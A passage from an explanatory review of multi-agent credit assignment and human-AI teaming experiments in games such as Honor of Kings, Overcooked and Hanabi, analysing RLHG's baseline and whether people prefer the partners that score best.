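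This also casts doubt on Gao and colleagues' view that faulty credit assignment explains why the HRE agent followed its partner throughout the game in their tests. The human reward includes participation in team fights, and an agent that stays close may well make it easier for the person to join fights and survive them. The agent may have followed its partner because the objective rewarded the results of doing so.

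The baseline itself turns out to matter less than the description of the method suggests. The average positive gain is the average human return of the helpful actions minus V₀ᴴ. When RLHG subtracts this from the gain, V₀ᴴ cancels:

Âᴴ(s, a) = Qᴴ(s, a) − (average Qᴴ of the actions that beat the baseline)

V₀ᴴ now determines only which actions enter the average. In the three-action example, a baseline of 5 would give the same advantages as a baseline of 4, because helping would still be the only action with a return above it. With a baseline of 2, all three actions would count as helpful, their average return would be 4.33, and RLHG's advantages would equal HRE's. As the agent improves and more of its actions beat Wukong's, the two methods should become more alike.

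### Where a real difference could come from

Actual training uses a limited number of games, restricts the size of each update and relies on networks that make errors. Any lasting difference between RLHG and HRE must come from one of these departures from the exact calculation.

Limited data is the most obvious candidate, since researchers often subtract a baseline to reduce noise, but in the three-action example RLHG's baseline makes the noise worse. The average squared advantage is about 4.33 for RLHG and 1.56 for HRE. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per action, both methods have the same expected update, so RLHG's larger individual updates only add noise. Other numbers would not reverse this result, because the mean return is the baseline that minimizes the average squared advantage, and the average return of the helpful actions is never below the mean. HRE has to estimate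 that mean, though, and a bad estimate could cancel its benefit.

The limits on updates are a more promising explanation. Both agents train with a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much one batch of games can change the policy. A sample stops pushing an action's probability up after a 20% rise if the action's advantage is positive, or down after a 20% fall if it is negative. Wukong's version adds another limit for negative advantages when the new probability is more than three times the old one.

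These limits depend on whether an advantage is above or below zero, and RLHG changes where that zero falls. In the example, RLHG learns only from the games in which the agent followed idly or left, while HRE also learns from those in which it helped. Once the limits apply, the two methods may no longer make the same change on average, and it isn't obvious which method this favours.

Errors in the networks' predictions could matter too. HRE has to learn Vᴴ while the agent's play keeps changing, so its predictions are always slightly out of date. RLHG starts the second stage with a baseline network that has already trained for 12 hours and has a fixed target. Gao and colleagues gave both methods the same training resources, but they don't say whether HRE's human value network had similar prior training. If it didn't, HRE may have spent its early training updating a good policy with poor predictions.

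Errors of this kind would be harmless if the returns came only from observed rewards. But Wukong's training uses generalised advantage estimation, which mixes observed rewards with a value network's predictions for later states. The lemma doesn't cover an error about a later state, because that error depends on the agent's action, which affects which state comes next.

Gao and colleagues don't specify which network supplies these later predictions for the human return in RLHG. The predictions might be the baseline plus the predicted positive gain. That sum would be too high wherever only some actions help, because it leaves out the unhelpful ones. RLHG would then draw the agent towards states where it has a chance to help, which might be an advantage over HRE. This explanation would differ from the one Gao and colleagues give.

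Changing one part at a time could separate these explanations. For instance, a researcher could give HRE a pre-trained value network, or have RLHG subtract the average of all gains instead of the average of only the positive ones. Gao and colleagues report tests with different values of α and ξ, but none that isolates the baseline or the filter.

### A filter that may or may not apply

The argument so far assumes that the filter for positive gains affects only the gain network, but the two versions of the paper differ on this point. In the January 2024 preprint, Gao and colleagues state that the filter applies to both the policy update and the training of the gain network, while in the conference version they mention only the gain network. In both versions, the formula for the policy update contains no filter, and the detailed algorithm applies the filter only to the gain network.

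If the filter did apply to the policy update, the expected updates of RLHG and HRE would no longer be equal. Suppose the program sets the human advantage to zero whenever the gain isn't positive. In the three-action example, idle following and leaving would then have a human advantage of 0. Helping already has 0 because it is the only helpful action, so its gain equals the average. The agent would therefore learn nothing about helping from this state.

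The outcome would be worse with two helpful actions. If the gains were 3, 1 and −1, the average positive gain would be 2, and the filtered advantages would be +1, −1 and 0. Training would make the action with a gain of 1 less likely but would not discourage the harmful one.

On another reading, the program replaces negative gains with zero before it subtracts the average. The advantages in the original example would then be 0 for helping and −2 for both idle following and leaving. The agent would learn to help, which matches the stated aim of encouraging only effective help, but training would treat making things worse for the person the same as leaving them no better off.

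The detailed algorithm is the best evidence for what Gao and colleagues did, and it suggests that they used no filter on the policy. Checking the training code would settle whether they did.

### Difference rewards and COMA

Researchers had worked on credit assignment among agents long before RLHG. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed difference rewards for systems in which many agents share one score. Each agent receives the team's score minus the score the team would have had if that agent had done something else, usually a fixed default action:

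Dᵢ = R(a) − R(a with agent i's action replaced by a default)

If the person wins the duel whatever the agent does, both terms are 1 and the agent's reward is zero. The gains in the three-action table are the average difference rewards the agent would receive if idle following were the default. RLHG's gain is similar, with "let Wukong play on from here" as the default.

Unlike RLHG, a difference reward compares the actual score in a particular situation with the score if the agent had acted differently and everyone else had acted the same. If the person had a lucky duel, the luck appears in both scores and cancels. RLHG subtracts an average over many possible games, so the luck remains in the gain. The drawback of difference rewards is that someone has to calculate what would have happened, usually by rerunning a simulator or building a model of the score.

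Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid those extra simulations. Their method, COMA, trains a network called a critic to predict the return for any combination of the agents' actions. To judge one agent's action, it holds the other agents' actions fixed and subtracts the average prediction over everything that agent might have done, weighted by its policy:

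Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) · Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by a′)

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′. In the three-action example, where only one agent acts, COMA applied to the human return would subtract 4.33, just as HRE does. Foerster and colleagues prove that their baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and they present COMA as a way to learn the same thing with a clearer signal. That description would fit RLHG better than the claim that it stops the agent from learning to seek unearned rewards.

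COMA addresses a credit problem that RLHG leaves open. In Honor of Kings, four agents play alongside the person. The policy update that Gao and colleagues published uses a single human advantage for the joint action of all four, so if one agent joins the person's fight while the other three are far away, all four get the same credit. RLHG's baseline tries to separate the agents' contribution from the person's, but not one agent's contribution from another's. With enough games, this error averages out. With limited data, it could teach several agents to repeat whatever they were doing when one teammate helped.

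### Harmful goals

RLHG increases whatever the human reward measures, so it will also help a person pursue a harmful goal. Gao and colleagues raise this danger and compare it with the risks of other advanced game agents, including OpenAI Five. They call for regulation and scrutiny during research and development to ensure that the human goals do not harm society. They also recommend that anyone who releases a pre-trained agent restrict how others can fine-tune it, for example by requiring that the fine-tuning improve people's safety.

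These precautions depend on the people who develop and release the agent. The algorithm cannot detect a harmful goal, and a restriction on fine-tuning would be hard to enforce once someone else has a copy of the agent and the computing power to train it.

A milder form of the problem can arise in an ordinary match with two people on the same team. If both want the same monster and the human reward counts only one of them, RLHG gives the agent a reason to help that person take it from the other. Gao and colleagues trained and tested their agents with one person per team and leave helping several people with different playing styles to future work.

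## Experiments on how win-trained agents play with people

Most experiments that pair people with win-maximising agents measure the team's score. A low score can show that the partners got in each other's way or that one of them stood idle, but not whether the person achieved a goal of their own. These experiments are therefore much better at detecting poor coordination than at detecting when an agent ignores its partner's goals.

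### Five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues came close to running the test that would separate the two faults, because they gave one agent a human model but still rewarded it only for the task. They compared three agents in five small kitchens. The first learned by self-play, and the second by population-based training (PBT), in which a group of agents practise together and altered copies of the best replace the worst. The third practised with a behaviour-cloned human model.

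| Layout | What the cooks have to manage |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions in a tight space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work so that each cook does the jobs their side of the kitchen suits |
| Coordination Ring | Travelling between opposite corners without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Passing items across, because neither cook can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter instead of carrying them around it |

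Before involving people, the researchers tested the agents with a stand-in, a second human model built from separate recordings. In games of 400 steps, the self-play and PBT agents scored very well with copies of themselves but struggled with the stand-in to match an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with a human model did better, but it fell short of an agent that had practised with the stand-in, because its human model was inaccurate.

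The same pattern appeared in a program that does no learning and instead recalculates the best joint plan for both cooks after every step. It scored far lower with the stand-in than with a copy of itself, largely because its plans relied on its partner moving as efficiently as possible. An exact model of its partner raised the score, but with an imperfect model the program got stuck in loops.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five layouts with one of the three agents. The agent trained with a human model scored highest in three layouts and roughly matched the better of the other agents in the remaining two. In some cases it also beat pairs of people. Its overall advantage was statistically significant against self-play (p = 0.01) and PBT (p < 0.01). However, the test had 224 residual degrees of freedom with only 60 participants, so it must have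 counted several games by the same person as separate observations, and the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

The advantage was smaller with people than with the stand-in, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play and PBT agents always carried a soup to the serving area by the same route, even when the person was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. In Coordination Ring, these agents acted as if all traffic would go one way, clockwise or anticlockwise, in any given part of the task, and they kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. The team's score is the same whichever partner learns to yield, so it doesn't show how much of the adapting the person did.

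In Asymmetric Advantages, people didn't adapt so easily. The self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for the person to deliver the soup from it, while the person was filling the bottom one. The agent trained with a human model used both pots. But in one of the two starting positions its training went badly and it left most of the hard work to the human model, so a win-maximising agent can evidently do too little as well as too much.

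Practice with a human model may have helped because of the model's randomness rather than its likeness to people. The model acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so its partner sees more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely to be the main cause, since PBT and the planning program should also cope with variety and both had the same trouble. But they accepted that practice across enough situations might recover most of the lost performance, and Gessler and colleagues' later work on state coverage makes that more plausible. Either way, the agents' reward stayed the same, so the improvement can't have come from giving more weight to what the person wanted.

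### An agent that freezes

Training an agent with a human model prepares it only for the kinds of play the model contains. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) showed this with the agent that Carroll and colleagues had trained on a human model and released publicly.

In Coordination Ring, the efficient strategy is to pass items across the middle counter, which saves both cooks a long walk. The person began by putting an ingredient on the counter. The agent then froze for about 80% of the remaining game before placing an onion in a pot, and the team scored 0. By playing repeatedly, the researchers found a routine the agent could follow, in which each cook fetched onions separately and both walked clockwise. This earned 40 points, or two soups.

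Paleja and colleagues suggest that the counter strategy may have been missing from the recordings used to build the human model. Their demonstration doesn't show how often ordinary players would trigger the freeze, but passing items over a counter isn't an unusual idea. The failure is also a clear case of misfit, because the agent shared the person's score and so had an incentive to pick up the ingredient.

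### Agents that work alone

A second kitchen, Optional Collaboration, offers more points for soups that mix onions and tomatoes. Paleja and colleagues wrote two fixed scripts for it. When both cooks worked separately on single-ingredient soups, the team scored 306. When they passed ingredients across the counter to make mixed soups, it scored 408, a third more.

The researchers then tested an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), in which a new agent practices with copies of several self-play agents saved at the start, middle and end of their training. The FCP agent averaged 295 points with its simulated partner, slightly below the script for working separately. People who played with it couldn't score far above 306 either.

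Paleja and colleagues' explanation is that about a third of the practice partners are untrained and act at random, so the agent learns to work alone. A rough calculation suggests this explanation is incomplete. Suppose working separately scores 306 with a capable partner and half that, 153, with a random one, while trading scores 408 with a capable partner and nothing with a random one. If a third of partners are random, trading averages 272 and working separately averages 255. Working separately is better only when more than 40% of partners are useless. Some half-trained partners may have been useless too, or the trained ones may never have learned to trade, in which case the agent had nobody to practise trading with.

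This agent comes closer to dominance than the one that froze, because it has learned to treat its partner as dispensable. But its habit makes the team score about 100 points less than it would by trading, so a reward for winning would favour a more cooperative agent if training could find one.

### A better player and a worse team

In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) studied how a strong but awkward teammate affects a person's own play, which Overcooked scores don't show. They replaced one member of a human team with an automated player. Teams played Dash and Dine, a Super Mario Party game that gives them one minute to collect a recipe's ingredients.

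Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), an interview with Kogut, describes the design. Participants first played four rounds alone so that the researchers could measure their skill, then formed 110 teams of two. Each pair of teams, which the researchers called a "firm", shared a room, a screen and a table of ingredients. After six rounds, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams for six more rounds.

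Playing alone, the automated player collected 7.5 ingredients per round and people collected 6.4. Based on those solo scores, swapping one person for the automated player should have raised a team's total from about 12.8 ingredients to 13.9. Instead, the mixed teams collected 8% fewer than unchanged teams in the first round after the swap. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last.

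The people became less productive after the automated player arrived, according to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance Challenges and Insights*. They were worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into teammates more often. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also report less trust and less individual effort. In the interview, Kogut draws on surveys from the middle and end of the experiment and attributes these changes to the automated player making the team less sociable, which lowered people's motivation. If that is right, a capable agent can weaken its own team by discouraging its human teammates, and an agent trained with a fixed human model would never encounter this effect in training.

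The losses were largest for low- and medium-skilled teams, while teams of highly skilled players collected slightly more with an automated partner. All-human teams at the same table also did worse in the first round after the swap and accounted for half of their firms' loss.

Any newcomer disrupts a team's routines, so a new human partner might have caused some of the same drop. To account for this, the researchers planned to randomly assign new human players as well as automated ones, according to an earlier abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI*. Kogut says that both kinds of change disrupt routines but that only the automated player disrupted the neighbouring team. The quick recovery suggests that people were learning the newcomer's habits.

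The automated player came with the game and is probably a set of hand-written rules, so the experiment is better evidence about how people react to a highly capable automated teammate than about reinforcement learning. Mixed human-AI teams may do worse even without a difference in ability. The University of Newcastle's *The best team player* (2023) describes a game like Pong in which researchers matched the AI's skill to the human players', and all-human teams still outperformed mixed ones.

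### Letting people edit their teammate

Paleja and colleagues tried to make agents fit their human partners better by letting the person change the agent. The agents they trained each followed a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the kitchen that ends in an action such as "get an onion". They also made both cooks move at the same time, because otherwise an agent's superhuman speed could raise the score without any collaboration.

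Fifty people took part, ten in each of five groups:

- The first group could see the agent's tree after each round and edit it.
- In the second group, the agent retrained itself for five minutes on the person's recent play and then displayed its new tree.
- The third group could look at the tree but not change it.
- The fourth group had the same fixed tree but never saw it.
- The fifth group played with an FCP agent, whose policy was an ordinary neural network.

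Everyone played four rounds in Forced Coordination and four in Optional Collaboration, and was told to aim for the best possible score in the last one.

In Forced Coordination, the FCP group's best scores were significantly higher than those of all four tree groups, although several people who edited their agent outscored everyone in the FCP group in the third and fourth rounds. In Optional Collaboration, the editors outscored the groups whose tree never changed, and the FCP group's lead over the editors wasn't significant. Both groups with changing trees improved from round to round there. Seeing the tree without being able to edit it made no measurable difference to the score, and no group came near the trading script's 408 points.

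The comparison with FCP is hard to interpret because the tree agents started out weaker. With its simulated partner, the tree agent averaged 315 points in Forced Coordination and 171 in Optional Collaboration, against 403 and 295 for the FCP agent. Editing might help an agent that already played well more, or it might help less because there would be less to fix. Editing also suits some people better than others. Participants who knew decision trees improved more in Optional Collaboration, and ratings of the editing screen's usability averaged 58 with a standard deviation of 28.

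### Sharing the steps of a task

Editing requires the person to do the adapting. In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) instead built HA² (Hierarchical Ad Hoc Agents), an agent that divides its work into steps a person would recognise. A "manager" chooses the next step from a list of 12, such as picking up a dish or serving a soup, and a "worker" moves the cook to carry it out. The manager learns from the usual 20 points per soup, while the worker earns +1 for completing the chosen step and −1 for failing to.

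HA² splits the agent into a manager and a worker to prevent odd habits. An agent that controls every movement may learn to put an onion in the pot only when its training partner stands on a certain square, facing a certain way. In HA², the worker gets no reward for what the partner does, and the manager can't control the movements, so neither can easily learn such a habit.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trained one version of HA² with a human model and another with an FCP population. They compared each with an ordinary agent trained with the same kind of partner. After exclusions, 47 people took part in the first comparison and 24 in the second. Each person played an 80-second round with each agent in every layout. HA² improved scores by more than 18.3%. The gains were significant overall and in Asymmetric Advantages, Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. In the other two layouts, the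 ordinary agents were already closer to the best score that pairs of people had achieved.

Simulations help explain where the improvement came from. The researchers tested the agents with unfamiliar artificial partners and then in kitchens with two tiles swapped.

| Training partners | Agent | Score with unfamiliar partners | Score in altered kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human model | Ordinary | 102.5 | 10.6 |
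| Human model | HA² | 151.6 | 111.9 |
| FCP population | Ordinary | 133.0 | 8.7 |
| FCP population | HA² | 157.0 | 127.3 |

In the altered kitchens, each agent played with a copy of itself, so the ordinary agents' average of about half a soup per game wasn't due to an unfamiliar partner. These agents had learned routines for particular kitchens. Some of HA²'s advantage with people may likewise come from playing more robustly, rather than from sharing a person's idea of the task. The worker also earned a bonus for using a counter when this saved steps, which may have helped in Counter Circuit.

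Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues dropped a pair of rounds if the person had completed fewer than five steps in either of them. This is a sensible way to remove rounds in which the person wasn't trying, but it would also remove rounds in which an agent had dominated and left the person almost nothing to do.

### Practice partners with human limits

Recordings of human play are expensive and can leave out a lot, as the freezing agent shows. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) does without them by training agents alongside artificial partners that have some of a person's physical limits. The game is a version of Lunar Lander in which one player fires a spacecraft's main engine and the other fires its side thrusters.

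The artificial partners see the game about 80 to 110 milliseconds late. Another 60 to 80 milliseconds pass between each decision and the button press, and the partner then has to wait before acting again. The partners also don't detect small changes in speed and tilt. Each of the 45 partners has its own delays and sensitivity, but all have the ordinary goal of landing well.

In a pilot, 20 people playing the game alone pressed the side thrusters an average of 0.94 times per second, compared with 1.62 for the limited partners and 6.12 for agents without limits. Across 22 measures of play, the limited partners were closer to people than the unlimited agents were. They still reacted faster than people, correcting a tilt after 131 milliseconds, compared with 286 for people.

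Simmons and colleagues have so far tested the resulting teammates only with other artificial partners. Averaged over four kinds of partner, the agent trained with limited partners scored 250.8, about the same as PBT (251.7) and FCP (244.4). It was the only agent that scored higher with unfamiliar kinds of partner (266.6) than with the kind it had trained with (203.4). But the limited partners were the hardest for every agent to play with, so its baseline was unusually low. In pairwise comparisons using the same unfamiliar partners, it did no better than PBT or FCP.

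The human study has ethical approval but hasn't yet taken place. In it, 100 people will play 20 rounds with each of four types of agent, plus 20 rounds alone before and after. The solo rounds will show whether a partner helps at all, which few of these experiments measure. The study can't show much about dominance, because each player has separate controls and neither can take over the other's job.

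### The cook who wants tomato soup

To detect indifference, an experiment needs a person whose goal differs from the team's. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of Overcooked with tomatoes. In one kitchen, tomato soup takes many extra moves, so the self-play partners used to train an FCP agent all learn to use onions. When a hypothetical person who dislikes onions picks up only tomatoes, the FCP agent spoils that person's plan.

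The agent had never practised with anyone who cooked tomatoes, so even this example doesn't show whether it spoiled the plan out of indifference to its partner's goals or from lack of practice. Its reward would explain the failure only if it still spoiled the plan after practising with such partners.

The experiments gave participants little reason to want anything but points. Paleja and colleagues told participants to maximise their score, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues paid a four-cent bonus for every dish served, and the Super Mario teams earned bonuses for performing well together. Some participants may have had other goals anyway, but the researchers didn't record whether anyone achieved them.

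## Experiments on whether people prefer the partner that scores best

Even people who play only for points can say which partner they prefer. If they always preferred the partner that scores best, designers could keep training agents for score and expect people to be content. Several research teams have recorded both the score and the person's opinion of the partner, and their results conflict.

### Two Hanabi partners with similar scores

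*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared SmartBot, the strongest rule-based Hanabi agent of the time, with a leading learned agent. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. The learned agent was trained with other-play, a method developed by Hu and colleagues. In earlier tests, SmartBot averaged 23.0 points out of 25 with a copy of itself, and the other-play agent averaged 24.1. The other-play agent also averaged 22.5 with agents it hadn't trained with and 15.8 with a small group of people. Siu and colleagues found no published scores for SmartBot with any partner but a copy of itself. They expected people to score higher with the learned agent and to prefer it because its training, unlike SmartBot's rules, was designed for cooperating with unfamiliar partners.

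Twenty-nine adults took part by video call. After a practice game, each played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The researchers balanced the order of the agents across participants. After every game, participants rated 12 statements from 1 to 7, including ones about whether they understood the agent's intentions and trusted it. At the end, they compared the two agents directly. The highest scorer won an extra $50 gift card, so participants had some reason to care about points.

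The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), yet participants clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure and generally viewed the learned agent negatively. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small difference in scores, but it would probably have detected one large enough to explain such a clear preference.

Some of the ratings did rise with the score. After higher-scoring games, people agreed more strongly that the team was playing well (r = 0.275) and that the game had gone well (r = 0.280). Their ratings of the agent's own play were not significantly correlated with the score. People apparently noticed when a game went well but did not credit the agent for it.

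Most participants considered themselves experienced at Hanabi, which may have helped SmartBot. Programmers often base rules like SmartBot's on what human players know about the game, so experienced players could have found its hints familiar, while beginners might have found both agents equally confusing. Experience correlated with higher scores in the SmartBot games (r = 0.247), and the correlation in the other games was weaker and not significant (r = 0.188). The two correlations are too close to show that experience helped more with one agent than the other.

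SmartBot and the learned agent both ignore what a person wants besides points, so people can't have preferred SmartBot for taking their other wishes into account. Misfit is the likelier explanation for the learned agent's poor ratings. Hu and colleagues built other-play to remove private conventions, but people still didn't like playing with the agent it produced.

### What predicts which agents people like

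An experiment with two agents can't show which property of SmartBot made people prefer it. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) looked for such properties in a larger Hanabi study. They measured a range of agents without involving people, had 241 people play with agents and give their opinions, and then correlated the measurements with the opinions. If a measurement from agent-only games predicted what people like, a designer could use it to screen agents before recruiting anyone.

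The measures drew on task performance, information theory and game theory. Siu and colleagues report that the human-AI team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than three other properties did.

**Action diversity** describes how widely an agent spreads its choices. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each action and the sum runs over all actions. In two-player Hanabi, a player can play or discard any of five cards, or give a hint about one of five colours or five ranks, which makes 20 actions. An agent that always chose the same action would have an entropy of 0 bits, and one that used all 20 equally often would have about 4.3 bits.

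In game theory, one strategy has **strategic dominance** over another, or dominates it, if it does at least as well with every partner and better with at least one. For example, an agent that scores 18 with one partner and 12 with another dominates an agent that scores 15 and 12 with the same two partners.

Researchers measure an agent's ability to team with other agents by its average score with partners trained by other methods, which they call inter-algorithm cross-play. Unlike a self-play score, this average doesn't reward private conventions.

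The finding that all three beat the final score depends heavily on RandomBot, an agent that picks its actions at random. An invented example shows how much one such agent can change a correlation.

| Agent | Average score with other agents | Average rating from people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 |
| B | 14 | 5 |
| C | 16 | 5 |
| D | 18 | 4 |
| Random | 0 | 1 |

Among agents A to D, the correlation between score and rating is exactly 0. Adding the random agent raises it to 0.90, but only because people dislike a partner who plays at random. The higher figure therefore does not help a designer choose among competent agents.

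When Siu and colleagues left RandomBot out, most of the advantage over final score disappeared.

| Measure | Correlation with people's preferences, without RandomBot |
|---|---|
| Final score of the human-AI team | 0.203 |
| Strategic dominance (two measures) | −0.200 and 0.166 |
| Ability to team with other agents | Not significant |

Ignoring sign, both dominance measures are now slightly weaker predictors than the final score. Of the three properties, only action diversity may still be a stronger predictor than the score, but its coefficient is uncertain because the paper gives it as 0.233 in the main table and 0.322 in an appendix.

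The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other. This share is about 4% for the final score and about 5% or 10% for action diversity, depending on which coefficient is right. If each of the 241 people counted once, the 95% confidence interval around the final score's correlation of 0.203 would run from about 0.08 to 0.32, so the data can't reliably rank measures this close together.

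The number of agents matters as well as the number of people. A measurement from agent-only games has one value per agent, so it is the same for everyone who plays with that agent. If people like one agent for its simple hints, all its other peculiarities will also seem to predict which agents people like.

Even a reliable link with action diversity would be hard to use. Random play has the highest entropy and makes a terrible partner, so more diversity can't always be better. An agent's moderate variety may simply come from responding to its partner, so a designer who rewarded entropy directly might get the variety without the responsiveness.

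The low correlation between the final score and people's ratings is more informative than the ranking. Siu and colleagues present their results as a challenge to common assumptions in reinforcement learning, and the data support them on the narrower point that a designer can infer little from a team's score about whether the person liked the agent. The correlation may be low partly because ratings are noisy and a single Hanabi score depends on the luck of the deal.

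### Ratings of cooperation and choices of partner

Researchers have also developed questionnaires about cooperation itself, and Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues (2024) piloted two of them in a study comparing a rule-based Hanabi agent with a learned one. They argue that performance alone isn't enough to judge an agent that has to work as a teammate. The pilot is useful for checking the questions, but it adds little evidence about which kind of agent people prefer.

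*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* presents two scales for measuring cooperation between people and AI, and tests them in three studies with 409 people in total. One study, with 94 participants, compared human, rule-based and learned partners in Hanabi. Across the three studies, both scales distinguished partners that cooperated well from ones that cooperated badly.

The scale for a single session draws on eight characteristics of a good partner in joint work, such as making its intentions visible, behaving predictably, knowing its own limits and accepting direction. None of the eight is about winning, and training an agent to maximise wins encourages them only as far as they raise the score. The second scale covers the team as a whole and what the person and the agent each contributed. If the agent did all the work, the person could give it the top rating for its contribution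 and rate their own contribution low.

Rating an agent doesn't commit a person to anything, so someone might rate an agent highly and still not want to play with it again. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had people play with an agent, rate it for warmth and competence, and then choose between another round with the same agent and a round alone. The ratings predicted these choices better than objective performance did.

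In the game they used, one player can gain at the other's expense, so an agent's apparent intentions have consequences for its partner. In Hanabi the two players share a score, so a cold but competent partner doesn't lower the person's score, and warmth may matter less. Choosing between an agent and no partner also differs from choosing between two agents, because a person may keep a mediocre partner to avoid playing alone.

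### A companion that leaves nothing to do

Unlike these studies, *What Can I Do for You* (Zhang, Zhao and Simeone, 2026) was designed to vary how much of the game was left to the person. It used a virtual reality puzzle in which the player has to push five coloured stones onto matching circles to open a door. A companion character, run by the language model GPT-4, can walk around the same space and push stones too.

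Twenty-four people played the puzzle in four ways, in varying order. After each, they filled in one questionnaire about workload and another about their experience, including challenge, autonomy and enjoyment. Higher scores mean a heavier workload on the first and a better experience on the second.

| What the companion did | Workload (0–20) | Experience | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
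| Nothing | 7.23 | 5.47 | 3 |
| Pushed stones when the player told it to | 5.59 | 6.16 | 10 |
| Proposed a plan, then shared the work | 5.06 | 5.89 | 11 |
| Solved the whole puzzle by itself | 3.69 | 2.61 | 0 |

The companion that did everything reduced the workload most, but people had by far the worst experience with it. One player said, "I don't know what I should do in this mode." This is an extreme case of dominance, as in the coin example.

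People had a significantly better experience when they gave the companion orders than when they played alone (p = 0.002), so help in itself wasn't the problem. The shared plan also scored higher than playing alone, but not significantly (p = 0.117). The same companion took part in all the assisted versions, so its ability can't explain why people liked some of them and not others.

The experience scores exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because several of the questions are about challenge, mastery and control, and someone who does nothing is bound to answer those negatively. But enjoyment also fell, and nobody chose the fully automatic version as their favourite.

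The four versions also differed in more than the amount of work left to the player, because in the automatic one the player couldn't talk to the companion or influence its plan. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the results as a comparison of four designs rather than a test of how much help is best. They could have separated the effect of having less work from the effect of having no input by adding a companion that discusses the plan with the player and then carries it out alone.

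Watching a companion do the work may be less unpleasant when the work is dull. One participant said an AI could take over the repetitive daily tasks in the game *Genshin Impact*. The puzzle was also easy, and several players said they could have solved it without help. In a game too hard for the player, an agent that takes over at the right moment might be more welcome.

The experiment shows how people react when an agent completes the task but does everything itself. It does not measure how often win-maximising agents end up doing this, because the companion had no reward for winning and never trained on the puzzle.

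### When people prefer the better player

In other games, the partner that scores best can also be the one people like most. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) paired people in Overcooked with an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) and with three others: one trained by self-play, one trained in a population of agents, and one trained with a human model like that of Carroll and colleagues. The FCP agent scored significantly higher with people than each of the others, and people strongly preferred it.

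This fits the game, where an agent that blocks a narrow passage or waits for a soup the person isn't going to bring both lowers the score and annoys the person. Training that removes the fault improves both the score and the person's experience. However, the result shows only that people would rather cook with the FCP agent than with three agents that fit them worse, not that they would choose it over a human partner or an agent that traded ingredients with them.

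Stronger contrary evidence comes from Capture the Flag in Quake III Arena. Jaderberg (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, describes agents that trained in a population, seeing only the screen's pixels and the game's points. Each agent also learned its own internal reward signal to supplement the reward for winning. In a tournament, the agents won more often than strong human players, both as people's opponents and as their teammates. Participants also rated the agents as more collaborative than their human teammates.

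That training didn't reward the agents for pleasing anyone. Their good rating shows that agents trained without regard to a partner's goals aren't always poor partners. These agents won games partly by following teammates and defending the base, which a human player can easily recognise as teamwork.

People do not generally favour agents over human partners. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies comparing people's responses to agents and to human partners that performed equally well. In four studies that used games, people found the agents less likeable, by 0.825 standard deviations on average. But across 15 studies of cooperative tasks, people were about as satisfied with agents as with human partners, and the difference of 0.081 standard deviations in favour of humans wasn't significant.

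The Capture the Flag agents therefore did well to be rated above people at all. But they also played better than the human teammates they were compared with, unlike the agents in Zhou and colleagues' review, so winning may have improved their ratings. Appearance could have helped too. The review found that agents were less likeable than human partners when the two looked different, but found no significant difference when they looked the same.

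*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, the hand-and-brain chess study, compares ratings from the 13 players who won with those from the eight who lost or drew. Because everyone had the same AI partner, the comparison gives some idea of how much winning can affect ratings.

| Rating of the partnership (0–6) | Winners' lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|
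| Alignment with the AI's moves | 0.76 | 0.056 |
| Trust | 0.92 | 0.117 |
| Cohesion | 0.88 | 0.025 |
| Satisfaction | 0.97 | 0.220 |

Winners gave higher ratings on all four scales, by nearly a whole point. Only the difference in cohesion is significant when tested on its own, and it would not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 usually used for four comparisons. With 21 players, a real effect of this size could easily fail to reach significance.

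The ratings may also have reflected how useful the partner really was. The AI partner, Maia, always played at a rating of 1500, while the participants ranged from 400 to 2200 and each faced an opponent close to their own level. Maia was therefore far stronger than a player rated 400 and their opponent, but was likely to spoil good positions for a player rated 2200. The weaker players may have won more often and had better reason to trust Maia.

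Maia learned to predict human moves rather than to win, so this study is evidence about ratings, not about win-maximising agents. It gives researchers a reason to check who won before relying heavily on people's ratings of a partner, including the ratings from Honor of Kings.

### Why the results differ

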